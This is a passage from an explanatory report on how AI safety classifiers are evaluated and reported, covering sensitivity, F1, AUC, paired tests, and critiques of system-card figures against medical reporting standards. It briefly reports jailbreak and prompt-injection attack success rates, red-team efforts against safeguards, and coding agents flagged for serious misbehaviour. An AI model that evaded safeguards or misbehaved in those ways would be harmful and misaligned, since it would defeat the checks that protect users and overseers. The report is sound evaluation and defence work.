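Llama's sensitivity was 46 points higher than OLMo's, but Llama flagged nearly everything. Gemma is clearly a better moderator of these items than Llama, since it missed about as many harmful ones and raised a third as many false alarms. OLMo and gpt-5.4-mini had almost the same false-alarm rate, so their misses can be compared directly, and gpt-5.4-mini missed far fewer harmful items. Llama missed fewer than gpt-5.4-mini but raised more false alarms, so we can't tell from these figures which is better at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones.

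When classifiers produce scores, the tester can remove most of this ambiguity by setting their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on development data, such as 2% of the harmless messages. The tester should then check that the rates are still close on the harmless test messages before comparing sensitivities.

Thresholds set on a development set match the classifiers' false-positive rates only approximately. If a threshold flags 20 of 1,000 harmless messages, its actual false-positive rate could be between 1.3% and 3.1%. In the MindGuard test, raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point raised sensitivity by about two, so a mismatch within that range could account for a difference of several points in sensitivity between two classifiers. With 10,000 harmless messages, which are usually easy to collect, the range narrows to 1.7% to 2.3%.

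Testers can also set classifiers to the same sensitivity and compare their false positives. Sword Health does this for MindGuard, which it claims produces significantly fewer false positives than general-purpose safeguards at high-sensitivity thresholds. This method suits crisis detectors because the buyer usually sets the required sensitivity first.

If a classifier gives only a label, the buyer can still work out how many false alarms come with each extra detection. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 messages show a crisis. At the rates measured on Verily's own dataset, Verily's filter would catch about 286 more of them than OpenAI's model and raise about 660 more false alarms, or 2.3 for each extra crisis caught. At the rates measured on Aegis, it would catch about 50 more and raise about 4,000 more false alarms, or 80 for each. A buyer might accept 2.3 false alarms per extra crisis but not 80.

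### Comparing F1 scores

Many papers rank classifiers by F1, which combines sensitivity and precision:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN).

F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, and it changes with the share of positives in the test. Hu ranks models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. OLMo ranks above Llama, with 0.639 against 0.443, although OLMo missed seven times as many harmful items.

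A tester can compare two F1 scores with the paired bootstrap, but not with McNemar's test, because F1 is not the share of a fixed set of messages that a classifier gets right. The tester resamples the test messages as for a single sensitivity, but keeps both classifiers' verdicts on each message together and subtracts one F1 score from the other in each resample. The middle 95% of these differences is the 95% confidence interval. If the numbers of positives and negatives were fixed in advance, the tester should resample each group separately.

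In the earlier example, A caught 380 of 400 harmful messages and raised 20 false alarms on 1,000 harmless ones, while B caught 368 and raised 8. Their F1 scores are 0.950 and 0.948. A paired bootstrap would give an interval for the difference of roughly −0.013 to 0.016, so the scores don't differ significantly, although A is significantly more sensitive and B significantly more specific. A report that gives F1 should also give sensitivity and specificity.

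### Comparing areas under ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, known as AUC or AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that separates positives from negatives perfectly.

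DeLong's test compares the AUCs of two classifiers run on the same items. For each positive, the tester calculates the share of negatives that score lower, counting ties as half. If three positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four negatives score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75. Their average, 0.917, is the AUC. For each negative, the tester also calculates the share of positives that score higher.

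The test then subtracts one classifier's share from the other's for every item. The standard error of the difference in AUC is

√(*V*₊/*n*₊ + *V*₋/*n*₋),

where *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the variances of those differences among the positives and the negatives, and *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of each. Dividing the difference in AUC by this standard error gives a result that the tester can compare with 1.96. Because the subtraction is item by item, the test takes account of messages that are hard for both classifiers, as McNemar's does.

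AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for comparing classifiers during development. But it gives weight to thresholds that no operator would use. Sword Health reports an AUROC of up to 0.982 for MindGuard, and two very different classifiers could have that figure. One might score every harmful message above 98.2% of harmless ones but below the other 1.8%. Another might score 96.4% of harmful messages above all the harmless ones and the remaining 3.6% at random. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first would catch nothing and the second would catch about 96%. DeLong's test would find no difference between them because it compares AUCs. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms therefore needs the sensitivity at that rate.

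## What published reports give, and what reporting standards ask for

Developers publish most of their figures on safeguards in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. These cards tend to be more precise about what a model can do than about how well a classifier catches its misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model produced a full working exploit of flaws in the Firefox browser in 131 of 250 trials, which is enough information to calculate a confidence interval. For the classifiers that block cyberattacks, the card shows recall only in a chart that pools all the categories of harm. It describes them as achieving "nearly the same coverage" as the classifiers for another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, but gives no figure for the difference.

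Three other cards give figures that readers might take for a classifier's sensitivity: Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which also covers the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

| What the figure describes | As printed | Number of items | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, harmful requests answered harmlessly | 98.76% (± 0.29%) | Not given | "±" not defined beside the table |
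| Claude Opus 5, the same | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | Not given | "±" not defined beside the table |
| ChatGPT agent, biology topic classifier | Recall 0.960 | Not given | None |
| ChatGPT agent, biology reasoning monitor | Recall 0.838 | Not given | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, high-risk biology jailbreaks refused | 85.8% (81.8, 88.9) | Not given | 95%, method not named |

Only the two recall figures are sensitivities of classifiers, and they have no intervals at all.

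### Harmless-response rates

Anthropic's harmless-response rate is the share of harmful requests to which the model's answer did not help with the harm. Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests without the real-time probes and monitoring it uses in production. The model gave a harmful answer to 3.66% of the requests, but the tests don't show how many of those answers the classifiers would have caught.

The undefined "±" could mean a 95% confidence interval or one standard error. For a rate of 96.34%, a margin of 0.16 percentage points implies about 53,000 independent answers if it is a 95% interval and about 14,000 if it is one standard error.

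The Opus 4.1 addendum gives enough detail to see how Anthropic probably calculated its margins. It lists separate rates for the model's standard and extended thinking modes, and for the older Claude Opus 4 in both modes. If "±" means a 95% interval, all four margins imply between 2,740 and 2,790 answers, so the simple Wald formula fits them well. The overall margin for Opus 4.1 is what the two modes' margins of 0.46 and 0.36 give if their errors are independent:

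√(0.46² + 0.36²)/2 = 0.29.

If Anthropic tested both modes on the same requests, the errors are not independent, because a request that gets a harmful answer in one mode is more likely to get one in the other. The correct margin would then be between 0.29 and 0.41 points, depending on the correlation.

Both cards show the usual faults of the Wald formula. Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% (± 0.09%) of harmless requests, an interval that starts below zero. A year later, the Opus 5 card gives 99% (± 2%) for appropriate behaviour in long conversations that test child safety on Claude.ai, an interval that extends to 101%. A margin of two points would be consistent with roughly 100 conversations, for which the Wilson interval is 94.6% to 99.8%. The card also gives "100.00%" with no margin for single requests about child safety, although a perfect score needs a margin too.

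Sometimes readers can't tell whether two models differ without the missing details. On the same requests, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.65% (± 0.15%) and Opus 5 scored 96.34%. Their intervals just touch at 96.50%. If these are 95% intervals and every answer is independent, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006.

Anthropic tested in seven languages and pooled two thinking modes. If it translated each request into every language, each request produced 14 answers. If the intra-cluster correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 4.9 and both margins of error more than double. An unpaired test then gives a p-value of about 0.21. A paired analysis of the same requests would probably find stronger evidence, but only Anthropic has the data for it. The gap between Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 97.46%, is large enough to remain statistically significant after these corrections.

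### OpenAI's recall figures

ChatGPT agent has a two-stage filter for biological threats. A fast topic classifier decides whether a message is about biology, and a slower reasoning monitor then decides whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI gives recall, precision and F1 for each stage:

| Stage | Recall | Precision | F1 | Misses per 1,000 positives | False alarms per 1,000 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
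| Topic classifier | 0.960 | 0.737 | 0.834 | 40 | 343 |
| Reasoning monitor | 0.838 | 0.647 | 0.730 | 162 | 457 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the recall and precision, but the false-positive rate can't, because it also depends on how many negatives each test contained. The topic classifier's 343 false alarms per 1,000 positives would be a false-positive rate of 3.8% if 10% of its test set was about biology, but 0.35% if only 1% was.

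OpenAI chose the topic classifier's threshold so that its recall would be at least 0.95. The card doesn't mention a separate test set. If OpenAI measured recall on the same data it used to set the threshold, the result was guaranteed to be at least 0.95. In that case, the precision is more informative, because it shows what share of the classifier's flags were false alarms at that threshold.

The two recalls can't be multiplied to show that the whole filter catches 80% of dangerous content, because the two tests had different positives. The topic classifier's positives were biology-related messages in a sample designed to resemble ordinary traffic, and most of them were presumably harmless. The monitor's positives were dangerous items that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty. A message about making a pathogen more infectious may be much easier to recognise as biology than a passing mention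 of yeast. The later card for GPT-6 Astra is better on this point because it reports a test of the stages together as one system.

Some of the monitor's test items were jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. They are useful for checking whether OpenAI has fixed known weaknesses, but they make the test harder than real traffic. They also make the test useless for comparing the two versions, because the earlier version missed all of these items by definition, so any discordant pair among them must favour the new one. A new version with the same overall sensitivity would appear better if it missed different messages.

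The jailbreak tests in the Astra card have this problem too, which OpenAI acknowledges. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI describes the older models' low scores as expected. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, compared with 97.3% for Astra. As a check on Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in its training. This makes Astra's score more credible, but a comparison with the older models would need prompts that weren't written to defeat them.

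A result from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, is closer to what a buyer needs because it covers the model and its safeguards together and gives both error rates. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. If benign requests outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, Astra would wrongly refuse about 22 more benign requests than Sol for every extra harmful one it stopped. OpenAI doesn't report the counts for this test either. "Refused" includes answers that a panel of models judged to lack substance, so the result depends partly on the panel's accuracy.

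### Intervals without a method

The table of jailbreak results in the OpenAI card gives 95% intervals but not the number of prompts or the formula. Readers can work out both for two of the five models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All ten of their refusal rates match a whole number of refusals out of 400. GPT-6 Sol's 85.8%, for example, is 343 out of 400, rounded. With 400 prompts, Wilson's formula with a continuity correction, which widens the interval slightly, reproduces all 20 interval limits to the last printed digit.

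The other three columns don't fit this pattern. GPT-5.5's 12.1% on one set doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 400. Astra's interval for 97.3% runs from 95.6% to 98.7%, which is too symmetrical for Wilson's formula at any sample size. If Astra refused 389 of 400, the formula used for the other two models would give 95.0% to 98.5%. The table seems to mix two methods, perhaps because OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the card nearly three weeks after its first release. The discrepancy is small, but readers comparing the columns have no warning of it.

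The counts allow a significance test that the card does not report. GPT-6 Sol refused 325 of the 400 "severe" biology prompts (confidence interval 77.0% to 84.9%), and Luna refused 292 (68.3% to 77.2%). The intervals overlap slightly, but both models faced the same prompts, so a paired test can compare them directly. If the models never failed on the same prompt, Sol alone refused 108 prompts and Luna alone refused 75, which gives an exact p-value of about 0.02. Any shared failures would make the p-value smaller, so Sol did significantly better however many failures they shared.

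Elsewhere the card says that several declines in safety scores are "not statistically significant" without naming a test. It also says that the reasoning monitor performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5, which is a non-inferiority claim, but it gives no margin.

OpenAI prints counts in some places. When it simulated its coding agents on 50,319 internal tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 66. If each flag was on a different task, the exact paired p-value is about 0.03, and any overlap would lower it. The earlier ChatGPT agent card reports that the agent passed "8 / 8" manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data. With that count, readers can calculate that the Wilson interval starts at 68%, so the perfect score is weak evidence. The same table gives the agent's recall for asking permission before a financial transaction as "100.0%",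 without the number of cases.

Unusually, the ChatGPT agent card also explains a weakness in the confidence intervals for its capability tests. OpenAI computes them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. This leaves out some of the variation between problems, so the intervals can be too narrow in small tests. A similar note would suit safeguard results, but the card gives its recall figures without intervals.

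### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Research papers generally give more detail. Radau named Wilson's method and ran paired tests, as did Latif and colleagues. Nelson and colleagues published counts for all three crisis filters. However, neither Latif and colleagues nor Nelson and colleagues published the discordant counts.

Leaderboards mostly rank products by a single number. GuardRate, a leaderboard of guard models, at least states that its metrics are point estimates. Two products ranked next to each other may differ only by chance, and readers cannot tell whether they do without knowing the number of test prompts.

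A missing confidence interval matters much less when the test is very large. With the 43,393 positives that Harsh and colleagues used, the 95% margin of error for Qwen3Guard's sensitivity would be about 0.35 points if the prompts were independent, but the sensitivity changed by 37 points depending on how they counted "controversial". The most important thing to report for a benchmark of that size is therefore the rule for what counts as a flag, though for a test of 105 prompts it may well be the interval.

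Classifiers may eventually get their own documentation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material, along with the cards for its general-purpose models.

### Rewriting one figure as a full result line

OpenAI has not published the counts behind the reasoning monitor's result, "recall 0.838, precision 0.647, F1 0.730", but the three figures rule out very small tests. If each item counted once, the smallest test that reproduces all three would be one where the monitor caught 88 of 105 positives and raised 48 false alarms. The Wilson interval for 88 out of 105 runs from 75.6% to 89.6%. If the monitor had caught 419 of 500 positives, the interval would run from 80.3% to 86.8%.

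A full result line based on the smallest test might read:

> At the settings used in ChatGPT agent in July 2025, the biology reasoning monitor flagged 88 of 105 dangerous items (sensitivity 83.8%, 95% Wilson interval 75.6% to 89.6%). It also flagged 48 of 200 other biology items (specificity 76.0%, 95% Wilson interval 69.6% to 81.4%). Biology experts labelled every item. We chose the items for difficulty, and 30 of the 105 dangerous items were jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Each item came from a different seed. We fixed the settings before the test and ran each item once.

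The sensitivity, the expert labels and the choice of hard items come from the card. The counts are the smallest that fit the card's figures. The 200 negatives, the 30 old misses and the last two sentences are invented to show what OpenAI would need to supply. The line is under 100 words, and a developer who has run the test already knows everything in it.

If the developer also wants to claim an improvement, the line needs one more sentence: "Of the 75 dangerous items left after excluding those chosen because of earlier misses, the new version caught nine that the old one missed, and missed four that the old one caught." These counts, also invented, give an exact p-value of 0.27, so the improvement would be unproven. Readers could not tell this from the two versions' recall figures alone.

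### What medical standards ask for

Medical researchers have had a checklist for this kind of report since 2003. The current version, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy Studies (STARD) 2015, lists 30 items to report. Item 23 is a "cross tabulation of the index test results" against the reference standard. For a safety classifier, this is the two-by-two table of counts. Item 24 is "estimates of diagnostic accuracy and their precision (such as 95% confidence intervals)".

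Other items cover most of the errors that a confidence interval doesn't account for. Authors should define the threshold and say whether they fixed it in advance, state whether the people who assigned the reference labels knew the test's results, and explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results. They should also give the "intended sample size and how it was determined", which helps readers see whether testing stopped when the results looked good.

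STARD is weaker on comparisons. Item 14 requires the "methods for estimating or comparing measures of diagnostic accuracy", so a paper has to name its paired test. No item requires the discordant counts, so a paper could follow STARD fully and give a complete two-by-two table for each classifier, and readers still couldn't repeat the comparison.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the STARD checklist to diagnostic tests that use AI. It adds items on the AI system, where the data came from, how researchers divided the data between training and testing, and whether the system performs differently for different groups of people. The items on data would have helped readers of the ChatGPT agent card, who can't tell whether OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold on the test data.

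The FDA's 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity both as fractions, such as 490/500, and as percentages, such as 98.0%, with two-sided 95% confidence intervals. If developers of AI safety classifiers did the same, readers would not have to guess the sample size or uncertainty behind each percentage.

The guidance also restricts the word "sensitivity". If a manufacturer compares a new test with something other than an accepted reference standard, the FDA wants the result called "positive percent agreement", because the comparison shows only how often the two methods agree. OpenAI's topic classifier would fall under this rule. It was tested against "binary synthetic labels", which came from a program rather than experts, so its recall of 0.960 measures agreement with that program. The monitor's expert labels are much easier to justify as a reference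 standard.

The FDA also warns against the common practice of retesting only the samples on which the new test and the comparison method disagree, then recalculating sensitivity with the corrected labels. Rechecking only a safety classifier's apparent misses biases its measured sensitivity upwards in the same way.

### Standards for AI evaluations

STREAM (2025) is a standard for how AI developers report benchmarks that measure whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. The details to report include the uncertainty of each score and the number of runs. STREAM does not cover the classifiers meant to stop people from using that knowledge. A developer could therefore follow it for every biology benchmark in a system card and still give only a single figure for the recall of its biology filter.

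NIST's two documents from 2026 are broader. AI 800-2, which NIST issued as a draft in January, sets out practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, including statistical analysis and the reporting of uncertainty. AI 800-3 deals with statistical models for estimating performance beyond the test items. The approach it favours, a generalized linear mixed model, estimates a difficulty for each item and an ability for each system from all the results together. In its simplest form, the log-odds that system *j* gets item *i* right are

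ability of *j* − difficulty of *i*.

The model accounts for pairing because every system faces the same item difficulties. It can also handle clusters by including a term for each seed or language. However, it requires assumptions about how difficulties are distributed, and a test with very few misses contains little information to check them. The model offers little advantage over McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on independent messages, but it could replace dozens of separate calculations for 14 classifiers tested on translated prompts over several runs.

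| Document | Written for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| STARD 2015 and STARD-AI | Authors of studies of diagnostic accuracy | Only where a journal requires it |
| FDA guidance (2007) | Manufacturers of diagnostic tests | No, it makes recommendations |
| STREAM | AI developers reporting chemical and biological benchmarks | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 and 800-3 | Evaluators of language models | No |

None of these was written for safety classifiers. AI 800-2 comes closest, because most guard models are language models and developers usually test them on automated benchmarks. The FDA's rules on devices, which are binding, would not cover a general content filter but could cover a crisis detector sold as a medical device. The 2007 guidance would then indicate what evidence the agency expects for the detector.

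Some AI developers have legal duties to disclose their safety work. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Both deal with how a company assesses and manages severe risks, but neither specifies a format for reporting a classifier's sensitivity. A company can therefore meet them and still publish only "recall 0.838".

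### Should AI developers adopt the medical rules?

The argument for adopting medical reporting standards is that a count of misses among known positives has the same uncertainty whether the positives are tumours or bomb-making questions. Medical researchers have also spent decades learning how such studies mislead, and AI developers are repeating several of their mistakes, including choosing thresholds on the test data and using labels that depend on the system under test. Once the test is done, publishing the two-by-two table takes almost no extra work.

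The main argument against applying STARD, the reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, to safety classifiers is that patients don't try to defeat the test. Tumours will look much the same next year, but people who want to get past a classifier will study it, change their prompts and try repeatedly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems with automated attacks, estimated that malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages would succeed against Astra at least once in 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, only 0.6% of single attempts would succeed, so a defence that stopped 99.4% of single attempts would stop only 91.5% of attackers who tried 15 times. STARD has no item for the number of attempts.

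A sensitivity measured on a fixed set of prompts doesn't show how much effort a determined attacker needs, and for such attackers the effort may be more informative than a percentage. Anthropic reports that one outside team spent roughly 100 hours attacking the Opus 5 safeguards and completed one of the test tasks, using a method Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another team spent around 16 hours without completing any. These figures can't be converted into a sensitivity.

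Developers also update classifiers far more often than manufacturers update blood tests. OpenAI says it can rapidly update its prompt-injection filters when it learns of new attacks. A formal accuracy study for every update would slow down urgent fixes, and the classifier would be replaced before a journal published the study. Harmful prompts can also be dangerous to publish, unlike blood samples, and OpenAI keeps part of its safeguards report private for that reason.

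These are good reasons not to copy the medical approval process, and to add some items that medicine doesn't need, such as the version tested, the date, the number of attempts allowed and what the attackers knew. The counts are still needed, because a sensitivity figure has to be correct at the time it is reported, even if adaptive attackers make it go out of date sooner. Frequent updates also make a short, standard result line more useful, because readers will want to compare versions.

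A developer can also keep its test prompts secret and still allow a paired analysis. It can publish a file with one row per test item, giving an arbitrary item number, a seed number, the reference label and each classifier version's verdict, but no prompt text or narrow harm categories. Anyone could then check the counts, account for clusters and run McNemar's test on two versions.

Developers may not follow a voluntary standard. In medicine, few editors refer to the voluntary SAMPL guidelines, whereas reporting in Nature journals improved after the journals changed their policy. System cards have no editor, so the pressure would have to come from regulators or large customers. A buyer can require the two-by-two table and the discordant counts in the contract without waiting for a standard.
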